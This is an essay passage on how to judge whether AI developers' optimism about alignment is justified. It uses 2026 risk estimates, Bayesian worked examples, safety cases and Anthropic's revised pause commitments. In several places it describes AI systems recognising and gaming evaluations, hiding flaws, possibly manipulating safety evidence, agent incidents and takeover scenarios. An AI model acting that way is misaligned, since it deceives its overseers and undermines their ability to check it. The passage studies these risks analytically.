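Hubinger supports AI-assisted alignment research. In his essay he calls it "a very good plan", the description Dickens complained about, but adds that people must still work on the hard parts themselves, that the automated researcher also has to be aligned, and that a company in a race may not have time to wait for its results. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger still considered the current risk low when he gave his estimate in September 2026. The estimate therefore fits what he wrote ten months earlier about systems that do not exist yet.

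### What Amodei says and what he implies

In an interview on stage, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. He did not say whether he meant mass unemployment or mass death, and critics complain that few people outside the field know what the phrase means.

On 26 January 2026, around the time of Leike's post, Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027, and to consider whether it would be hostile. He rejects the view that AI this capable would inevitably seek power, which he says mistakes a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. But he accepts a more moderate version.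 He writes that AI that is intelligent, coherent, able to act for itself and hard to control is plausible, and is a recipe for existential danger. He also thinks trouble is especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it could then do many more things, including hiding what it does.

Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei's essay at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks it caricatures people more worried than Amodei. Amodei says they assume an AI would pursue one narrow goal with total dedication. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, since a system with a hundred goals has as much use for power as a system with one.

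Greenblatt's objection bears more directly on the second premise. He wrote that Amodei strongly implies that Anthropic "has this covered", by which he meant that if Anthropic were the leading company and had a small lead to use for caution, it could build powerful AI without imposing an unreasonable risk on everyone. Greenblatt did not believe this, and he expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff didn't either. He also thought that someone who skimmed the essay might miss how severe the possible outcomes were.

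The essay says it is not meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", so it contains no probability that a critic could show to be too low. Greenblatt was objecting to the impression it gave. But his guess about the staff held up well, as Hubinger and Marks showed in September with public admissions that a reader of the January essay would probably not have expected.

This is a difference between public tone and what people inside a company believe, and it is closer to Dev's fault than to Clara's. Amodei may believe the 25% he stated and have chosen a calm tone because he thinks alarm provokes a backlash, the reason his essay gives for avoiding "doomerism". His readers would still come away less worried than his own figures warrant.

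In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as the one in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). This shows that the company is not concealing the possibility of catastrophe. But it is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks catastrophe is, because lawyers advise companies to list every serious risk, and investors can sue over one that the company left out.

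### Two researchers who became less worried

The largest shifts towards optimism came from people who did not work at frontier developers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his job in AI safety in December 2025. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because he thought current methods would be enough.

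One of his reasons is that learning from human text gives models a fairly good understanding of human values, which researchers in the 2010s did not know how to provide. The other is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since each one is expensive, improves rather slowly during training and is only somewhat better than the last.

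A man who quits his job because he thinks the problem is nearly solved has no obvious stake in saying so. His departure also shows how the safety field can become gloomier when optimists leave, even if nobody changes their mind. But the second reason is a forecast about the pace of progress, and Christiano now thinks it could well be wrong.

Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction more sharply, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that he thinks current models are more aligned than he had anticipated and is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to supervise stronger ones. Going from 40% to 8% requires observations that are about 8 times as probable if humanity survives as if AI destroys it, and going from 50% to 5% requires a ratio of 19.

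Hubinger would say that the good behaviour of current models cannot provide a ratio like that, because they would probably behave well in either case. Dalrymple may have had other grounds, such as deciding that some of the arguments behind his old estimate were mistaken. Correcting a mistake can justify a large change in an estimate without new experiments. His critics would need to know which arguments he gave up before accusing him of overreacting. Transformer points out that even a 5% chance of extinction might make AI the greatest danger humanity faces.

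The short essay *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* draws a more limited conclusion. Its author thinks the good news is that the first AI systems to transform the economy may be rather stupid in many ways, and that people could get a lot of useful work out of them before dangerous abilities arrive. When a reader objected that most of the risk comes from the superintelligences that would follow a few years later, the author agreed. He replied that the news made AI-assisted research look more viable but did not show that alignment would happen by default.

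Greenblatt's views are similarly mixed. Basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into them than he had hoped. He also thinks that many things will start to break down once models are far more capable than people. His 7% risk estimate assumes a serious international effort, so it does not apply to the present course.

### Two researchers who raised the alarm

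Coxon had spent three years training models when he resigned. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. In his post, which drew over 115 million views, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

According to The Next Web, Coxon thought that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not call the work fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. Coxon had been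 at Anthropic for only four months, so his word on the company's conduct is limited evidence. He was better placed to report what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed his account within days. Nolan reports that in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had also signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

Christiano is harder to dismiss as an outsider or a disappointed employee, because he helped invent training on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote at the time that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs, 2026). Two months later, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

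He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he does not equate takeover with extinction. His estimates of a 10% risk in the coming year and a 50% risk over three years are consistent only under the conditions he attaches. The 50% assumes that nobody slows down, and on that assumption he puts the one-year risk well above 10%. He also expects much of the risk to come later. If the risk were constant, 50% over three years would mean about 21% a year, twice his figure for the coming year.

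He based his alarm partly on what he had seen in the previous three to six months, including the summer's incidents with AI agents. He said this was roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a lecture in which he said that AI systems also notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. He told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. They might then be unable to delay safely, because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the models, and their risk assessments might not reveal a problem in time.

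### What wishful thinking would and would not explain

People at these companies have said things that they would not have said if a wish to succeed determined their statements. Their alignment lead said publicly that they had no plan, and a new board member called the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that safer AI would require more powerful AI, which is the sort of belief critics call hopium. But Nolan reports that in the same post he described racing towards self-improving AI as risky and supported both voluntary and binding limits on the pace.

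A high estimate of the risk can still be wishful, though. If the evidence pointed to a 60% chance of extinction, somebody who said 10% because she could not face the truth would be as guilty as Clara. MIRI's leaders would say that Hubinger's figure is far too low, and the shock it gave television viewers doesn't refute that objection.

The dates explain some of the disagreement. Garriga-Alonso, Leike and Dalrymple gave their optimistic assessments between December 2025 and January 2026. Coxon and Christiano spoke after the summer's incidents, which involved Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. An optimist who had counted the models' good behaviour as evidence in the winter would need to explain why the incidents had not changed his estimate at all by the autumn.

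New evidence cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Leike and Hubinger were at the same company and wrote within two months of each other. They agree that current models are fairly well aligned, that developers have yet to face the hard part and that AI should help with it, but they differ in how much help they expect. Christiano's position is close to theirs. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and hopes AI systems will find the answer while their own abilities are growing rapidly. Leike considers the same untested step and says the problem increasingly looks solvable. The 2025 audits cannot show which of them is right, because people could still read everything those models wrote.

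## How to tell supported optimism from hope

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger drew different conclusions from much the same evidence, so asking who is better informed won't settle the matter for an outsider. Six questions can help an outsider find out how someone arrived at an estimate and what would change it, though each can mislead.

### Would the estimate have fallen if the result had gone the other way?

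Suppose a researcher gives AI-assisted alignment research a 30% chance of success. Her company's AI system then does well on a benchmark of research tasks. She thinks this result had a 90% chance of happening if the plan will work and a 70% chance if it won't, because a system can pass a benchmark and still be no help with a superintelligence. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises her estimate to about 36%.

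On the same figures, the system had a 0.1 probability of doing badly if the plan is going to work and 0.3 if it isn't. A bad result should therefore have lowered her credence to about 13%. Before the test, she gave a good result a probability of 0.76. If she weights each possible credence by the probability of the result that leads to it, the average is

0.76 × 35.5% + 0.24 × 12.5% ≈ 30%

which is where she started. This holds for anyone whose figures are consistent. If she would have dismissed a bad result as teething trouble and stayed at 30%, she isn't entitled to go above 30% after a good one. Somebody whose credence rises on good news and never falls on bad news will end up confident whatever happens.

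Leike does well on this test because he wrote a worried memo in 2025 when the models looked bad and became more optimistic only when they improved. Most people leave no such record, and once they know a result, they can easily persuade themselves that they would have taken the opposite result seriously. A company whose estimate would fall after a failure also passes the test, but it learns almost nothing if it runs only experiments that are nearly sure to succeed.

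### Does the evidence concern the hard case?

The researcher now tries the system's methods on a large commercial model, and they don't help, as happened in the one such trial in Anthropic's April study. She gives this failure a 40% probability if the plan will work, because research often fails to transfer at first, and 70% if it won't. Her credence that the plan will work falls from 36% to about 24%, lower than before the benchmark.

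The researcher starts again from 30%, this time with a different experiment. One AI system writes a stack of alignment papers and deliberately hides serious flaws in some of them. Reviewers with AI assistants don't know which papers are flawed, but they find nearly all the flaws. She gives this result a probability of 0.8 if the plan will work and 0.1 if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 8, so her credence rises to about 77%. If the reviewers had missed most of the flaws, it would have fallen to about 9%. This experiment gives her much stronger evidence than the benchmark because Leike's plan cannot work unless people can tell good research from research that only looks good.

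These inputs are illustrative, and people usually dispute the inputs rather than the arithmetic. A critic would probably question the 0.1. She might say that today's models hide flaws clumsily, so reviewers could well find them even if the plan will fail later. If she replaces the 0.1 with 0.5, the same success raises the credence only to 41%. She and the optimist then know what they disagree about and can make the experiment harder, for instance by having the strongest available model hide the flaws and giving the reviewers a much weaker assistant.

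A critic can also misuse this question, because every experiment is an easier stand-in for something. Aircraft designers trust wind tunnel tests of small models because they know how airflow changes with size. Alignment researchers have no comparable scaling rule. They could start looking for one by repeating the hidden-flaw experiment with widening gaps between the author's ability and the reviewers', and measuring how quickly the reviewers' success declines.

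### Was failure defined in advance?

Someone who sees a result before deciding what counts as failure can usually find a way to call it a success. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say in the essay what finding would change his mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

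Anthropic has been more specific about when AI would be speeding up AI research dangerously. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that the company would reach if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two.

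But Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, as the company was getting close to it. The July revision excluded cases where AI help only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A company determined not to reach the threshold could have waited for a doubling in models it already had. Anthropic therefore changed how it judged the threshold,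 but it also announced an awkward result that it could have delayed.

Changing a definition can be legitimate, because the original may have been a bad one. Anthropic (2026) cited biological weapons as an example when it explained its February rewrite of the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Outsiders can reasonably ask a company to date and explain its revisions, as Anthropic does, and can be more suspicious when a revision makes it easier for the company to carry on. The July revision made it easier by narrowing what counts as reaching the threshold.

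### Do informed people with less at stake agree?

Praise for a plan means more when it comes from people who would lose nothing if the plan failed. The broadest attempt to collect such judgements is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence, gathered up to 3 June, was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

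The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. Grades were lower for "existential safety", which covers how companies are preparing for the most severe failures. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies got an F. Reviewers described the companies' efforts there as "entirely inadequate".

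These reviewers don't share the optimists' confidence in the companies' preparations, but they have their own stakes in the debate. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Max Tegmark, who wrote "The Hopium Wars", co-founded it. Of the seven reviewers, David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk and Sneha Revanur runs an advocacy group. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

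A company's safety grade also doesn't measure how likely its alignment plan is to work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely the models perform. Success depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be, so a badly prepared company could succeed and a well prepared one could fail.

METR has seen much more of one company's evidence, because Anthropic gave it the private version of the August risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose any such removal.

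METR knows more than the index's reviewers, but it depends on Anthropic for access. If both groups judged a plan sound, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than either opinion alone. At present, METR's reassurance covers only models that existed in July, while the index's low grades concern preparations for systems that don't exist yet.

### Have earlier dated forecasts held up?

People who have often been right about what they could achieve, and by when, deserve more trust the next time. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company stated "moderate confidence", warned that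 progress on a research problem is hard to predict, and finished on 6 October. Critics should ask for forecasts like this one, with a date, a measure and a stated confidence. OpenAI's Superalignment team also set a date, mid-2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in its first year.

One success is weak evidence that a company's confidence is generally justified. Suppose a company gives itself an 80% chance of reaching each of ten independent goals, and it reaches six. That result is only about three times as likely if the company's true success rate is 60% as if it is 80%. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to reveal moderate overconfidence, and most developers have published fewer than ten that anyone could check.

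Companies also choose which goals to announce, and they can most easily put dates on work they already understand. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the jailbreak goal, and a program can count successes on that task. It has a weaker record of tracking the pace of its own research. In its October filing to investors, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that this had happened before. A developer that leaves a problem until it becomes urgent needs to notice such an acceleration in time.

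### Did the company stop when it said it would?

A company that promises to stop gives up nothing until the condition for stopping is met. Its actions then show how much weight it gives to its own doubts. Anthropic's promises are the easiest to track because it publishes each version of its policy and a list of changes.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

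Anthropic kept part of this promise in May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards for the models that needed them. But it had made the promise somewhat easier to keep. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define each level's tests before building models that required the level below. In May it stopped requiring its third-level security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not warrant such protection. It later wrote that it had been able to introduce the third-level safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", but that this might not hold at higher levels.

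On 24 February 2026, before it reached those higher levels, Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also thought some of its planned safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It had considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

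Anthropic therefore removed its own stopping point before reaching it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still consider this a broken commitment. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute call such changes "moving goalposts", and the institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival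 is close behind. Anthropic would then lose the most by stopping, and it says only that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic has nevertheless paused training when no published rule required it to. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. No particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety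 concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

It is hard to say how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. If the company keeps doing this, Lifland expects it to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

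A company's conduct reflects competitive pressure as well as belief, so the withdrawn promise is weak evidence of wishful thinking about alignment. But it does matter to a plan that relies on the company stopping. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of success if the company stops whenever its tests look bad, and a 30% chance if it carries on. If the company is equally likely to do either, the plan's overall chance of success is 55%. Anyone who quotes the 80% is assuming that the company will stop, which it has not promised to do.

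### What a safety case can add

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A safety case can show which claims an estimate depends on, so a critic can dispute a specific claim instead of the author's general optimism.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. In numbered claims, the company argues that its current models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. It then lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often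 than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Setting the argument out like this helps readers see whether its supports are independent. Suppose somebody starts with a 50% credence that a model has hidden misalignment, and four independent pieces of evidence each divide the odds by three. Together they divide the odds by 81, and the credence falls to about 1%. But if all four depend on the model failing to recognize tests, and it does recognize them, they may count for no more than one piece of evidence, which would leave the credence at 25%, or for nothing, which would leave it at 50%.

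Some people want regulators to go further and halt a company's development until it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments may stop a company too late, like a driver who brakes only when he is near a cliff.

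Engineering has examples of false comfort like this. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Westover's objection is strongest against treating an approved safety case as permission to proceed. A company can still learn from trying to write one, because it has to notice where it has no argument. Its own AI systems will make this harder to do honestly. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the assessment.

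### The same questions for pessimists

Pessimists should also be able to say what would lower their estimates of the danger. Hubinger has already lowered his estimate of the danger from training on text alone. The experiment with hidden flaws would be a good test for others. Suppose a pessimist gives the plan only a 5% chance of working, but accepts that the reviewers would succeed with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the reviewers succeed, she should raise her estimate to about 30%. If she wouldn't change it, she should say which probability she rejects.

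Critics who treat the incidents of 2026 as evidence of danger also have to accept that a quiet year would have been evidence of safety. Suppose a pessimist thinks a year with such incidents is 90% likely if the plan will fail and 60% likely if it will work. If she starts out 5% confident that the plan will work, the incidents should lower her confidence to about 3%, but a quiet year should have raised it to about 17%. If she would have explained a quiet year as AI systems biding their time, she can't count the incidents as strong confirmation.

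Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score, even when they have a time limit, as Paul Christiano's 10% risk of a takeover within a year does. If an optimist puts the same risk at 1%, a year without a takeover is only 1.1 times as probable on the optimist's view as on Christiano's, so it is very weak evidence for the optimist. Forecasts without a time limit are even harder to test. Pessimists could make their views easier to check by also predicting smaller things, such as how often models of a certain ability will hide their cheating by a certain month.

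Informed people with less at stake are also hard to find on this side. Lifland wants nobody to build dangerously capable AI until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely, and he doubts they will know within a year or two. That condition is reasonable, but it isn't a test by itself, because people would first have to agree on what evidence justifies high confidence.

### If no test on weaker systems can settle the question

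The most serious objection to all six questions is that they rely on evidence from systems that people can still control. A system waiting for its chance to take over might help with research, find the hidden flaws and write an excellent safety case, so developers could not tell from any number of such successes whether it was safe.

An optimist can reply that this objection leaves both sides relying on their priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing the evidence. If tests on weaker systems can't support an 80% chance of success, they can't support a 90% chance of extinction either. A pessimist who raises the objection needs other grounds for her figure, such as an argument about which goals training tends to produce. That argument may persuade people, but they can't test it on a superintelligence, and they can't test the optimist's either.

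The objection is strongest against tests where the system knows what its developers are looking for and can fake it. A weak system may be unable to hide its goals from people who examine its internals, or to find a flaw while only pretending to look for one. Tests on such systems can still show whether training tends to produce hidden goals, although stronger systems may turn out differently.

Pessimists can also argue that whoever creates a danger should have to show that it is acceptable, as a drug company must with a new drug. That argument concerns who should wait while the question stays open, and it gives nobody a reason to think the plan more or less likely to work. Before the next experiment, optimists and pessimists could each write down how probable its result would be if the plan were sound and if it were not. If they gave the same two probabilities, they would know in advance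 how much the result should change each side's confidence in the plan, even if they started from very different priors.
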